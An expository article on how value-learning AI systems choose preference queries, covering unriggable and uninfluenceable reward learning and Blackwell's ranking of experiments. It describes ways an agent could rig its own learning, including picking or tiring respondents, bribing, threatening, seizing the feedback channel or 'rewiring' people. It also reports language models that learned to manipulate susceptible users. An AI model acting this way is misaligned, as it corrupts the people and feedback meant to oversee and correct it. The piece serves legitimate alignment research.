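# Ranking an AI's preference queries by how much they reveal

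## Value learners and the requirement of unbiased learning

A value learner is an AI system that starts out uncertain about what it should aim for and learns this from evidence, usually people's answers to its questions. It has some freedom to choose what to ask, whom to ask, when, and in what words. Its query policy is the rule by which it makes these choices, together with any other action that changes the answers. Some query policies are clearly better than others. For example, asking a rested person a clear question reveals more about what that person wants than asking a tired person a leading one. It is harder to say in general what makes a policy better.

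One proposal from the AI literature is to require unbiased learning, meaning that the system must not be able to push the expected result of its learning in any direction by choosing which questions to ask. Another starting point comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out in the early 1950s when one experiment reveals at least as much as another, whatever the result is used for. A question to a human is an experiment in his sense. Blackwell's theory matters here mainly because some bad query policies satisfy the unbiasedness requirement, so the requirement has to be explained first.

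### Why an agent would learn its reward function from people

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to score well on a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each course of events. The rule is easy to write for chess. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else, because a player cares about the queen only as a means of winning. Most tasks are harder, since there may be infinitely many situations to score and small errors can lead to very bad behavior. Van Roy presents a theorem in which, if a reward function gives even slight credit to a stepping stone towards the goal, the best-scoring agent stays there forever.

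Designers let people supply the reward function indirectly. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a reward function that makes those picks likely. This often works better than writing the function by hand, but it can also fail. In an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top, apparently because people had favoured clips in which it made progress towards the key. Van Roy suggests that the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, just as King Midas would have fared better with a genie that checked whether he wanted even his food turned to gold.

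Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their formulation is now standard. A human and a robot play a cooperative game in which both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. Playing well therefore involves active learning by the robot and teaching by the human.

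### The motive to steer the answers

Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent acts on provisional values while it is still learning the final ones. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways a capable agent could use this to influence the answers it receives. It could pick its respondents, or wait until they were tired. It could use ambiguous wording, or choose between two hypothetical cases that are formally alike but provoke different reactions. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

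His worked example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is an agent that gives equal weight to two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which goal is right. Suppose it has already deduced that the reply will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and count them at half weight, scoring 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, the same agent would make an effort to ask.

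Systems that train on live feedback show a milder version of the same incentive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Williams and Carroll (2024) found more sinister behaviour in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards the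 rest. None of these models kept explicit probabilities over reward functions, so the results are evidence for the incentive but don't test any particular theory of it.

### Histories, policies and learning processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, supply the formal setting. The agent acts, observes, and repeats this $n$ times. The pieces are these:

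- A *history* $h_m = a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_mo_m$ is the record of the first $m$ actions and observations. $h_0$ is the empty history and $h_n$ a complete one.
- A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. A query policy is a policy in this sense, seen from the side of what it does to the answers.
- An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has a *prior* $\xi$, a probability distribution over the candidates.
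- A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to every complete history.
- A *learning process* $\rho$ assigns to every complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$.

The last definition is very permissive. Any rule at all for turning records into verdicts counts as a learning process, including absurd ones. The agent knows the rule and the probabilities, and it chooses its policy to maximise

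$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The history appears twice inside the second sum. All the problems arise because it is scored and also determines which reward function is used to score it.

The running example of Armstrong and colleagues is a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask one parent one question. There is one step ($n=1$). The actions are $M$ (ask the mother) and $F$ (ask the father), the observations are $B$ (banker) and $D$ (doctor), and the four possible histories are $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. Four environments cover the possible pairs of answers. In $\mu_{BD}$, for instance, the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The learning process is a face-value rule, meaning that the child adopts whatever answer it hears. After $B$ it is certain of the banker's reward function, $R_B$, and after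 $D$ it is certain of the doctor's, $R_D$, whichever parent answered. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so $R_B$ gives 10 on every history and $R_D$ gives 1.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

In the ideal case the right reward function is a fact about the world, which the agent can discover but cannot alter. To express this, Armstrong and colleagues introduce a second distribution, $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions given the *environment*, with no mention of what the agent did. A learning process is uninfluenceable for the prior $\xi$ if some such $\eta$ reproduces it on every complete history:

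$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The agent uses the history only to estimate which environment it is in, and it infers the reward function from that estimate.

Now suppose the agent has reached some partial history $h_m$ and asks what it will believe, on average, at the end. Write $E_\pi[\,\cdot \mid h_m]$ for the average over the ways the episode could continue from $h_m$ under a policy $\pi$. Taking that average on both sides gives

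$$E_\pi\big[\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho) \,\big|\, h_m\big] = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The step from left to right requires only that an agent's future probability for an environment equal its present one on average, which holds because its choice of actions gives it no evidence about which environment it is in. The right-hand side does not contain the policy $\pi$, so the expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

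That independence is a useful property in its own right, and a process can have it without being uninfluenceable. Write $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ for the average reward function that the process delivers after $h_n$. The process is unriggable for $\xi$ if, from every history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for all policies $\pi$. With only two distinct reward functions in play, this amounts to saying that no policy can change the expected probability of either. "Unbiased" is the older word for the same property. A note at the head of Armstrong's post *Rigged reward learning* explains that he switched from "bias" to "rigging" because "bias" already had too many meanings.

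An unriggable process has well-defined estimates along the way. Since the sum above does not depend on $\pi$, it can serve as the value of $e_\rho$ at the unfinished history $h_m$. Let the agent take any action $a$ next and then carry on as it likes. That is one more policy, so it must give the same total:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o) = e_\rho(h_m).$$

Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The estimates may change a lot, but the agent can't make them rise or fall on average.

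### Three things the child might know about its parents

Whether the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, merely unriggable or riggable depends on the prior, even though the face-value rule never changes.

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, so $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ have probability ½ each. The process is then uninfluenceable. The required $\eta$ gives $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ in $\mu_{DD}$, and asking either parent reveals which world the child lives in.

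Suppose instead that all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Each parent then says banker with probability ½, so the expected reward function is $\tfrac12(R_B + R_D)$ whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable. To show that it is still influenceable, assume that a suitable $\eta$ exists and consider the world $\mu_{BD}$, where the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine.

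1. After the history $MB$, the worlds $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_B$. So $\tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB}) + \tfrac12 P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, hence $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$.
2. After the history $FD$, the worlds $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely and the child is certain of $R_D$. By the same reasoning $P(R_D \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$, hence $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 0$.

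The two conclusions contradict each other, so no such $\eta$ exists. When the parents disagree, there is no fact for the child to discover, because its choice of parent determines the answer.

Finally, suppose the child knows for certain that it is in $\mu_{BD}$. Asking the mother leads to $R_B$, and asking the father leads to $R_D$. The child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable and can hardly be called learning.

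| What the child knows | Chance of $R_B$ if it asks the mother | Chance of $R_B$ if it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
| All four answer pairs are equally likely | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | riggable |

The top two rows contain the same numbers, so checking expected results cannot distinguish a child who is discovering the answer from one whose choice of parent determines it half the time. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expectations, but that counterpart need not correspond to anything the parents actually think.

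The middle row is also fragile. The chance of hearing "banker" is $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{BD})$ from the mother and $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{DB})$ from the father, so the process is unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally probable. Armstrong's 2021 post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that if the child finds one parent's diary before asking, the two probabilities will probably no longer be equal, making the process riggable. If the parents have agreed beforehand, a diary shifts the forecast for both answers equally, so the process stays unriggable.

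Armstrong found a related weakness in 2015. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but does not yet know which, and a reliable source is ready to tell it that the moral option is the harder one to make. That news would cut the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source, even though its probability that cake is right stays at ½ either way. Armstrong proposed requiring that the expectation stay the same conditional on every fact, but added that this might be too strong to be useful.

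### What unbiasedness buys

The main practical argument for the requirement is that a riggable agent can choose a *sacrificial* policy, as Armstrong and colleagues show. A policy is sacrificial if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every reward function the agent might end up with. We can extend the earlier example of the child who knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor by subtracting 1 point under both reward functions for asking the mother.

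| Action and answer | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, hear "banker" | **9** | 0 |
| Ask the father, hear "doctor" | 10 | **1** |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the face-value rule uses only the numbers in bold, because the mother's answer leads the child to adopt $R_B$ and the father's leads the child to adopt $R_D$. The child therefore compares 9 for the mother with 1 for the father, and asks the mother.

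A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* found the abstract version of this odd and made up a more concrete one. A machine can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and it concludes that giving is worth −1 and asking 1. Asking is worth more under both conclusions, but the machine still gives the heroin because it compares the 5 it would get from giving with the 1 it would get from asking.

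An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a sacrificial policy. The proof is short when there are two candidate reward functions, $R$ and $R'$. Suppose the agent's best policy were sacrificial, and call the policy that beats it the rival. Then some number $g$ lies above every score $R$ can give under the agent's policy and below every score it can give under the rival, and a similar number $g'$ exists for $R'$. Let $q$ be the expected final probability of $R$, which is the same under both policies because the process is unriggable. The rival is therefore worth more than $qg + (1-q)g'$ and the agent's policy is worth less, so the agent's policy was not the best. In the example with the penalty, the only step that fails is the one that treats $q$ as the same under both policies, since $q$ is 1 if the child asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father.

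Armstrong and colleagues also prove a converse. For any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy becomes sacrificial. Not every riggable agent makes a sacrifice, however. Without the penalty, the child who steers towards banking loses nothing, since $R_B$ and $R_D$ each give the same score on every history. A designer who knew exactly which reward functions were involved could check that the bad case does not arise. This is usually impossible for designers of value learners, who built one because they could not write the reward function down.

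The guarantee covers only losses that are certain. As the 2018 post explains, an unbiased agent can correctly choose a policy that is worse *in expectation* for every candidate. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct. Doing nothing scores 0 on both, while finding out which is correct and then acting on it scores 1 on that one and −2 on the other. The second policy's expected score on each reward function is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. It is still the right policy, because it scores −2 only on the reward function that turns out to be wrong.

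### Conservation of expected ethics

Before the terms "unbiased" and "unriggable", Armstrong called the requirement *conservation of expected ethics*. If $C(u)$ stands for the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function, then $E\big(P(C(u) \mid a)\big) = P(C(u))$ for every $u$ and every action $a$. He modelled the name on a law of ordinary reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$ that may or may not turn up,

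$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E),$$

so the average of one's possible future opinions must equal one's present opinion. Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from the witch trials: a virtuous life proved guilt, because witches dissemble, and so did a wicked one. Armstrong also notes the kinship with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that someone who knows what they will believe later should believe it now.

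For evidence about a fixed fact, conservation is a theorem, and every agent that updates by Bayes's rule obeys it automatically. For ethics, the designer has to ensure it, because an agent can update correctly by Bayes's rule and still predict that its reward function will be $R_B$ if it asks the mother, just as anyone can predict the effects of their own actions.

How much of a problem this is depends on whether designers can make values a fixed fact. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that they would do so by default in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. The usual Bayesian approach treats human preferences as a hidden cause of what people say, settled before the agent's first action, and Christiano could not construct an agent of this kind that would manipulate its teachers to change its own conclusion. Armstrong replied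 that he had not seen a decent proposal of this kind and that most suggested methods of value learning made the values depend on the agent's actions. Christiano is right about the mathematics, since a process of the sort he describes is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. Armstrong doubts whether anyone can build one, and in the 2020 paper he and his co-authors concede that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

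People's preferences may not be settled in advance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that they are and find that common training methods then reward a system for changing what people want. In their example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first push scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, and each later push scores +100 under his new ones, so over more than two steps, a system that maximises Bob's approval keeps pushing.

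Even when a process fully meets the requirement, the requirement constrains only its averages. Armstrong made this point in his 2016 post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, which lists five unbiased ways of asking, two of which involve building a robot to rewire the people who answer.

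## How random and reversed answers pass the unbiasedness test

The five options that Armstrong lists in *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* are these:

1. Don't ask.
2. Ask casually.
3. Ask emphatically.
4. Build a robot that rewires people at random, so that chance decides which answer they give.
5. Build a robot that works out which answer people are about to give and rewires them to give the other one.

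If the agent starts out thinking that two goals are equally likely to be right, all five options leave the expected result unchanged. Armstrong says the last two are not ideal but doesn't elaborate. In a comment, Ryan Carey pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already named roughly the same condition "Weak Desire Reflection". Armstrong gives no numbers, but a small example shows how much the five options differ.

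### The five options with numbers

Suppose a person prefers either A or B. The agent will deliver one of them and considers the two preferences equally likely. A delivery is worth 1 if it matches the preference and 0 otherwise. The person answers an emphatic question correctly 90% of the time and a casual one, which gets less thought, 80% of the time. The agent follows the face-value rule, so once it hears "A" it is certain that the person prefers A, whatever the reason for the answer.

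If the agent asks casually, it hears "A" when the person prefers A and answers correctly (½ × 0.8 = 0.4) or prefers B and answers incorrectly (½ × 0.2 = 0.1), for a total probability of ½. The total for the emphatic question is also ½ (0.45 + 0.05). The randomising robot produces "A" half the time by design. If the reversing robot predicts the answer to the emphatic question and swaps it, it also produces "A" half the time, because the predicted answer is "B" half the time.

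| Option | Expected probability of A | Payoff the agent credits itself with | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask casually | ½ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ask emphatically | ½ | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rewire at random | ½ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewire to the opposite | ½ | 1 | 0.1 |

After any answer, the agent is certain of its goal and delivers what that goal calls for, so it calculates its payoff as 1. Without an answer, it has to guess, and it calculates its payoff as 1/2. The true payoff is the probability that what it delivers matches what the person preferred before any robot interfered.

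The unbiasedness requirement constrains only the expected probability of A, and the agent maximises only the payoff it credits itself with, so nothing in the design depends on the true payoff. The agent rates four of the options equally, so it has no reason either to reverse people's answers or to avoid reversing them.

### Why an agent would rather flip a coin

Small differences in overhead break the tie. Suppose asking emphatically takes time worth 0.05 to the agent, and the randomising robot has an overhead of only 0.01. The agent then compares 0.95 with 0.99 and builds the robot, and the true payoff after overhead falls from 0.85 to 0.49.

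Armstrong's *Rigged reward learning* describes a domestic robot with a switch that sets it to tidy or to cook. Its owner will be home in an hour and is equally likely to choose either. If the robot sets the switch at random now, it knows its goal straight away and gains an hour of work. It hasn't biased the outcome, but the owner no longer has any say in it.

The post also explains this incentive with a graph, which is easy to reproduce for the choice between A and B. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that A is right. If it will learn nothing more, it does best by delivering the likelier option, for a credited payoff of $\max(p, 1-p)$. If it is about to become certain, it can count on 1. Certainty is therefore worth

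$$1 - \max(p, 1-p) = \min(p, 1-p)$$

to the agent, which is 0.5 when $p = ½$, 0.3 when $p = 0.7$ and nothing when $p$ is 0 or 1. In general, the value of acting without further information is a convex curve in $p$ (one that never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points), and the value of learning the answer at once is the straight line joining its ends. Armstrong observes that the gap between them measures the incentive to learn and also the incentive to randomise. Raising the stakes of a decision makes such an agent keener to ask, but it makes the agent equally keen to flip a coin.

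### Priors other than one half

The even split in the example flatters most of the options. Suppose instead that the agent starts out 70% confident that the person prefers A. If the person answers correctly with probability $a$, the chance of hearing "A" is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-a) = p + (1-a)(1-2p).$$

This equals $p$ only if the person never errs ($a = 1$) or the prior is exactly ½. With $p = 0.7$ the figures become:

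| Option | Expected probability of A | Payoff the agent credits itself with | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask casually | 0.62 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ask emphatically | 0.66 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rewire by a fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewire by a coin weighted 70:30 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Rewire to the opposite | 0.34 | 1 | 0.1 |

Reversal now fails the test, and it would fail even if the person never made mistakes, because it would turn 0.7 into 0.3. The fair coin fails too, but a coin weighted to match the prior passes, whatever the prior. Both honest questions fail because the person's mistakes pull the average towards ½. Only the weighted coin keeps the expected result the same as not asking, and it does worse than leaving the person alone.

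The honest questions pass the test under a better learning rule, Bayes's rule. Hearing "A" in reply to the emphatic question should then raise the probability of A to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, and hearing "B" should lower it to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. Weighted by how often each answer comes, these probabilities average exactly 0.7, the starting value.

Even at a prior of ½, reversal passes only if the agent doesn't know beforehand which answer the person would give, because the requirement applies from every partial history, not just at the start. If the agent saw that the person was about to say "A", it could choose its goal by leaving the person alone to get A or rewiring them to get B. In Armstrong's fifth option, a robot observes the person instead, so the agent can commit to the reversal while it still considers both answers equally likely.

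### The objection that nobody would build such a learner

Both robots exploit the face-value rule. In the comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Christiano dismissed such a rule as an ad hoc substitute for the Bayesian approach he was defending. A Bayesian learner whose model of its respondents includes the randomising robot knows that the answer carries no information, so it stays at ½ and credits itself with only 0.5. If its model includes the reversing robot, it treats "A" as evidence for B and gets the full 0.9 back, so the reversal does no harm.

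Taylor made the same case with numbers. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin and a 60% chance that they dislike it. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. Afterwards the person will say which is true, and they will be right 80% of the time whether or not they were given heroin. Giving heroin has an expected value of −1 and yields no extra information, so the AI doesn't give it. She argued that the AI would manipulate people only if it predicted their answers with one model and interpreted them with another, inconsistent one. She didn't know of anyone who had recommended that design.

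Armstrong denied that his argument needed inconsistent models. He considered it perfectly Bayesian for an AI to assume that people always act rationally and to infer their preferences from whatever they do. If such an AI holds someone at gunpoint and makes them report total happiness, it concludes that they enjoy being threatened.

Christiano and Taylor are right that a learner with an accurate model of its respondents is safe from both tricks. But Christiano conceded in the same exchange that such a model is very difficult to specify, and he was sceptical that anyone would manage it. The face-value rule is the extreme case because it ignores how the answers came about, but a learner that models only part of that process is still exposed to whatever its model leaves out.

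### Losing at chess on purpose

The agent choosing between A and B was indifferent to reversal, but Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which an agent prefers it. The agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and receives the reward function $R_W$, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black and receives $R_B = 1 - R_W$, which is 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

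The agent ends up with $R_W$ on heads if it leaves things alone and on tails if it swaps. Heads and tails each have probability ½, so swapping doesn't change the probability of ending up with $R_W$, and the process is unriggable.

An agent that doesn't swap has to win as white or at least draw as black. An agent that swaps can resign on the first move. If it was playing white, then white has failed to win and $R_B$ gives a reward of 1, and if it was playing black, then white has won and $R_W$ gives a reward of 1. The agent gets a perfect score by losing every game, though the designer wanted a chess player. The unbiasedness requirement doesn't prevent this because it controls how often each reward function comes up, but not which side the agent is playing when it does.

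Armstrong has proposed stronger versions of the requirement that would control such pairings. The 2014 version, from *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, says that the agent's actions should not change the expected probability of any statement that combines claims about the right goal with facts the agent cannot affect. The chess swap violates this because it changes the probability of the statement "the coin landed heads and the goal is $R_W$, or it landed tails and the goal is $R_B$" from 1 to 0. This statement amounts to saying that the agent is trying to win.

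The stronger condition is less helpful for comparing the five options. The corresponding statement is "the person prefers A and the goal is A, or the person prefers B and the goal is B". With a prior of ½, its expected probability is 0.5 if the agent doesn't ask, 0.8 or 0.9 for the two honest questions, 0.5 for random rewiring and 0.1 for reversal. These equal the true payoffs. But the condition requires all five probabilities to be equal, so it rejects the learning process whenever two questions differ in quality, and it gives no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1.

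### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated grid world, four squares wide and three high, where the agent plays the child and chooses a career by walking. The agent's father stands one square west of its starting point and its mother two squares east. A pile of money directly north of the starting point is worth 10 under the banker's reward function $R_B$, and a stethoscope directly south is worth 1 under the doctor's reward function $R_D$. Both functions subtract 0.1 for every turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

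Under the face-value rule, the first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each reward function half weight. For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues built a second agent whose correct reward function is, by definition, the one the mother would have named if the agent had walked straight to her. They call this construction counterfactual and explain it with an example. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging the message.

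Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every attempt. There were 36 states, one for each combination of the twelve squares and three possible opinions (banker, doctor or undecided). The agents explored at a rate of 0.1 and had at most ten steps per episode. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each setting and averaged the results, taking the mother's answer as the truth.

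| What the agent knows at the start | What the face-value agent learns to do | It expects | It truly earns | The counterfactual agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor (riggable) | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor (riggable) | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four answer pairs are equally likely (unriggable) | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
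| The parents agree, but on what is unknown (uninfluenceable) | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent makes opposite mistakes in the two riggable cases. When the mother is sure to say "banker", the agent walks to her and back to hear an answer it already knows, because the money counts in full only after she gives it. When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the agent avoids them, because it can still count the money at half its value while it is undecided.

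In the unriggable case, the agent can reach the money or the stethoscope in three turns by way of the father, or five by way of the mother. Visiting either parent makes it certain of its goal, so it visits the father, who is nearer. It expects 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. The counterfactual agent has to visit the mother, so it expects 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0.

What the face-value agent really earns depends on whether the parents agree. If both would say "banker", it takes the money and earns 9.7. If both would say "doctor", it takes the stethoscope and earns 0.7. In the two remaining cases it fetches the thing the mother thinks worthless and is left with the cost of three turns, −0.3. The four cases are equally likely, so the average is

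$$\frac{9.7 + 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3}{4} = 2.45.$$

The agent would have done better to ask nobody. Going straight for the money earns 9.9 if the mother favours banking and −0.1 if she doesn't. The average is 4.9, twice what the agent gets by asking its father. With all four answer pairs equally likely, the father's answer is statistically independent of the mother's, so it gives no information about her opinion. The agent asks him anyway because it takes two fewer turns than asking her.

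All these figures can be worked out by hand, so the training runs add only that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies without prompting. Nobody appears to have published a replication. The figure of 2.45 depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as the authority, and nothing in the face-value rule corresponds to that decision. If the father were the authority, the same walk would truly earn 5.2.

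### Ruling out influence altogether

The natural response is to require an uninfluenceable process, which only discovers a reward function already fixed by the environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) takes this approach and describes two ways to build such a process. The first is the Bayesian approach that Christiano defended, which includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The second is the counterfactual construction. The paper describes the aim as keeping the expected output of learning the same whatever the agent does. Strictly, that is the weaker property of unriggability, but both constructions are also uninfluenceable.

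Neither property guarantees that the agent will treat people well. Commenting on Armstrong's 2020 post *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman, who also works on the mathematics of safe agents, imagined a learning process that always settles on the same reward function, which is how much its human teacher smiles. No action can change that result, so the process passes, but the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman thought this line of mathematics was probably a dead end without added constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

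The fixed fact doesn't have to be relevant, either. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence, clarified*, Armstrong considers the rule that stealing cookies is wrong if and only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars. A child who can't create or destroy pulsars can't influence the verdict, and could learn it honestly with a telescope. Armstrong still rejects the rule, because values shouldn't depend on such things.

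The 2020 post has a less far-fetched case. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and meets two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. It could pick a guard at random and believe his answer, or first work out which guard is honest and then believe him. Armstrong shows that the AI can manipulate the second method. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain who is honest, and so never has to accept that guard's answer. Picking a guard at random counts as proper learning, even though the AI's chance of giving people what they want is still one half afterwards. If the guard says "cake", the AI learns that either he is honest and people prefer cake, or he is a liar and they prefer death.

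## Blackwell's theorem on comparing experiments

The AI learns something from the guard's answer about the guard and the preference taken together, but nothing about the preference alone. Since an answer can be informative about one thing but not another, ranking questions requires first specifying what the answers should reveal. In Blackwell's theory, this unknown is called the target variable, θ. In the example with A and B, θ is the person's preference before any robot interfered.

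### Experiments and garblings

An experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is a table with one row for each value of θ and one column for each possible answer. Each entry is the probability of that answer given that value of θ, so every row adds up to 1. The emphatic question, which people answer correctly 90% of the time, and the casual one, which they answer correctly 80% of the time, have the tables

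$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is for a person who prefers A, and the left column is for the answer "A". The table doesn't include the agent's prior or the stakes of its decision.

Now suppose a careless clerk records the answers to the emphatic question and gets one in eight of them (12.5%) the wrong way round. A second table describes the clerk, with a row for each answer given and a column for each answer recorded:

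$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.875 & 0.125 \\ 0.125 & 0.875 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the person prefers A, the record shows "A" with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. The other entries work out the same way, so $PK = Q$. The casual question is therefore a *garbling* of the emphatic one, meaning that anyone with an answer to the emphatic question can produce an answer to the casual one, with the right probabilities, by flipping it at random one time in eight.

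This is a statement about probabilities, and it doesn't imply that people who answer casually first think hard and then roll an eight-sided die. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, contrasts garbling with a stricter relation, in which knowing the outcome of one experiment is enough to know the outcome of the other. Checking the stricter relation requires knowing how the two outcomes occur together, while garbling can be checked from the two separate tables.

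The noise matrix $K$ must be the same for every value of θ, because otherwise the "noise" could carry information about θ. For example, a clerk who already knew θ could turn a series of coin flips into a perfect record by ignoring the answers and writing "A" for everyone who prefers A and "B" for everyone else.

Both of Armstrong's robots act as noise matrices on $P$. The randomising robot's matrix has ½ in every cell, and so does the resulting table. A coin weighted 70:30 gives a table with 0.7 and 0.3 in both rows, which is just as useless, because the answer has the same probabilities whatever the person prefers. Every such table is a garbling of every other experiment, so it is at the bottom of the ranking. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) points out that the experiment that reveals θ is at the top.

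The reversing robot swaps the two columns of $P$. Swapping them again restores $P$, so the emphatic question and its reversed version are garblings of each other and rank equally. This is why the reversal doesn't harm Christiano's Bayesian learner. Blackwell's ranking alone therefore gives a reason to reject the coin but not the reversal.

### Four equivalent claims

The theorem relates garbling to usefulness. A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a payoff for each action under each value of θ. The decision maker sees an answer and then chooses an action, possibly at random. Any rule for doing this has a *payoff profile*, which lists its expected payoff for each value of θ. If θ has finitely many values and each experiment has finitely many answers, the following claims about $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent:

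1. *Garbling.* There is a noise matrix $K$ such that $Q = PK$.
2. *Value.* In every decision problem and for every prior, the best expected payoff with $P$ is at least as high as the best expected payoff with $Q$.
3. *Attainability.* In every decision problem, every payoff profile that some rule attains with $Q$ is one that some rule attains with $P$.
4. *Spread.* The posterior probabilities from $P$ are a mean-preserving spread of those from $Q$. In other words, one can turn the distribution of posteriors from $Q$ into the distribution from $P$ by splitting each posterior into several that average out to it.

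When these claims hold, $P$ ranks above $Q$ in the Blackwell order. The order is partial, since for many pairs of experiments neither is a garbling of the other.

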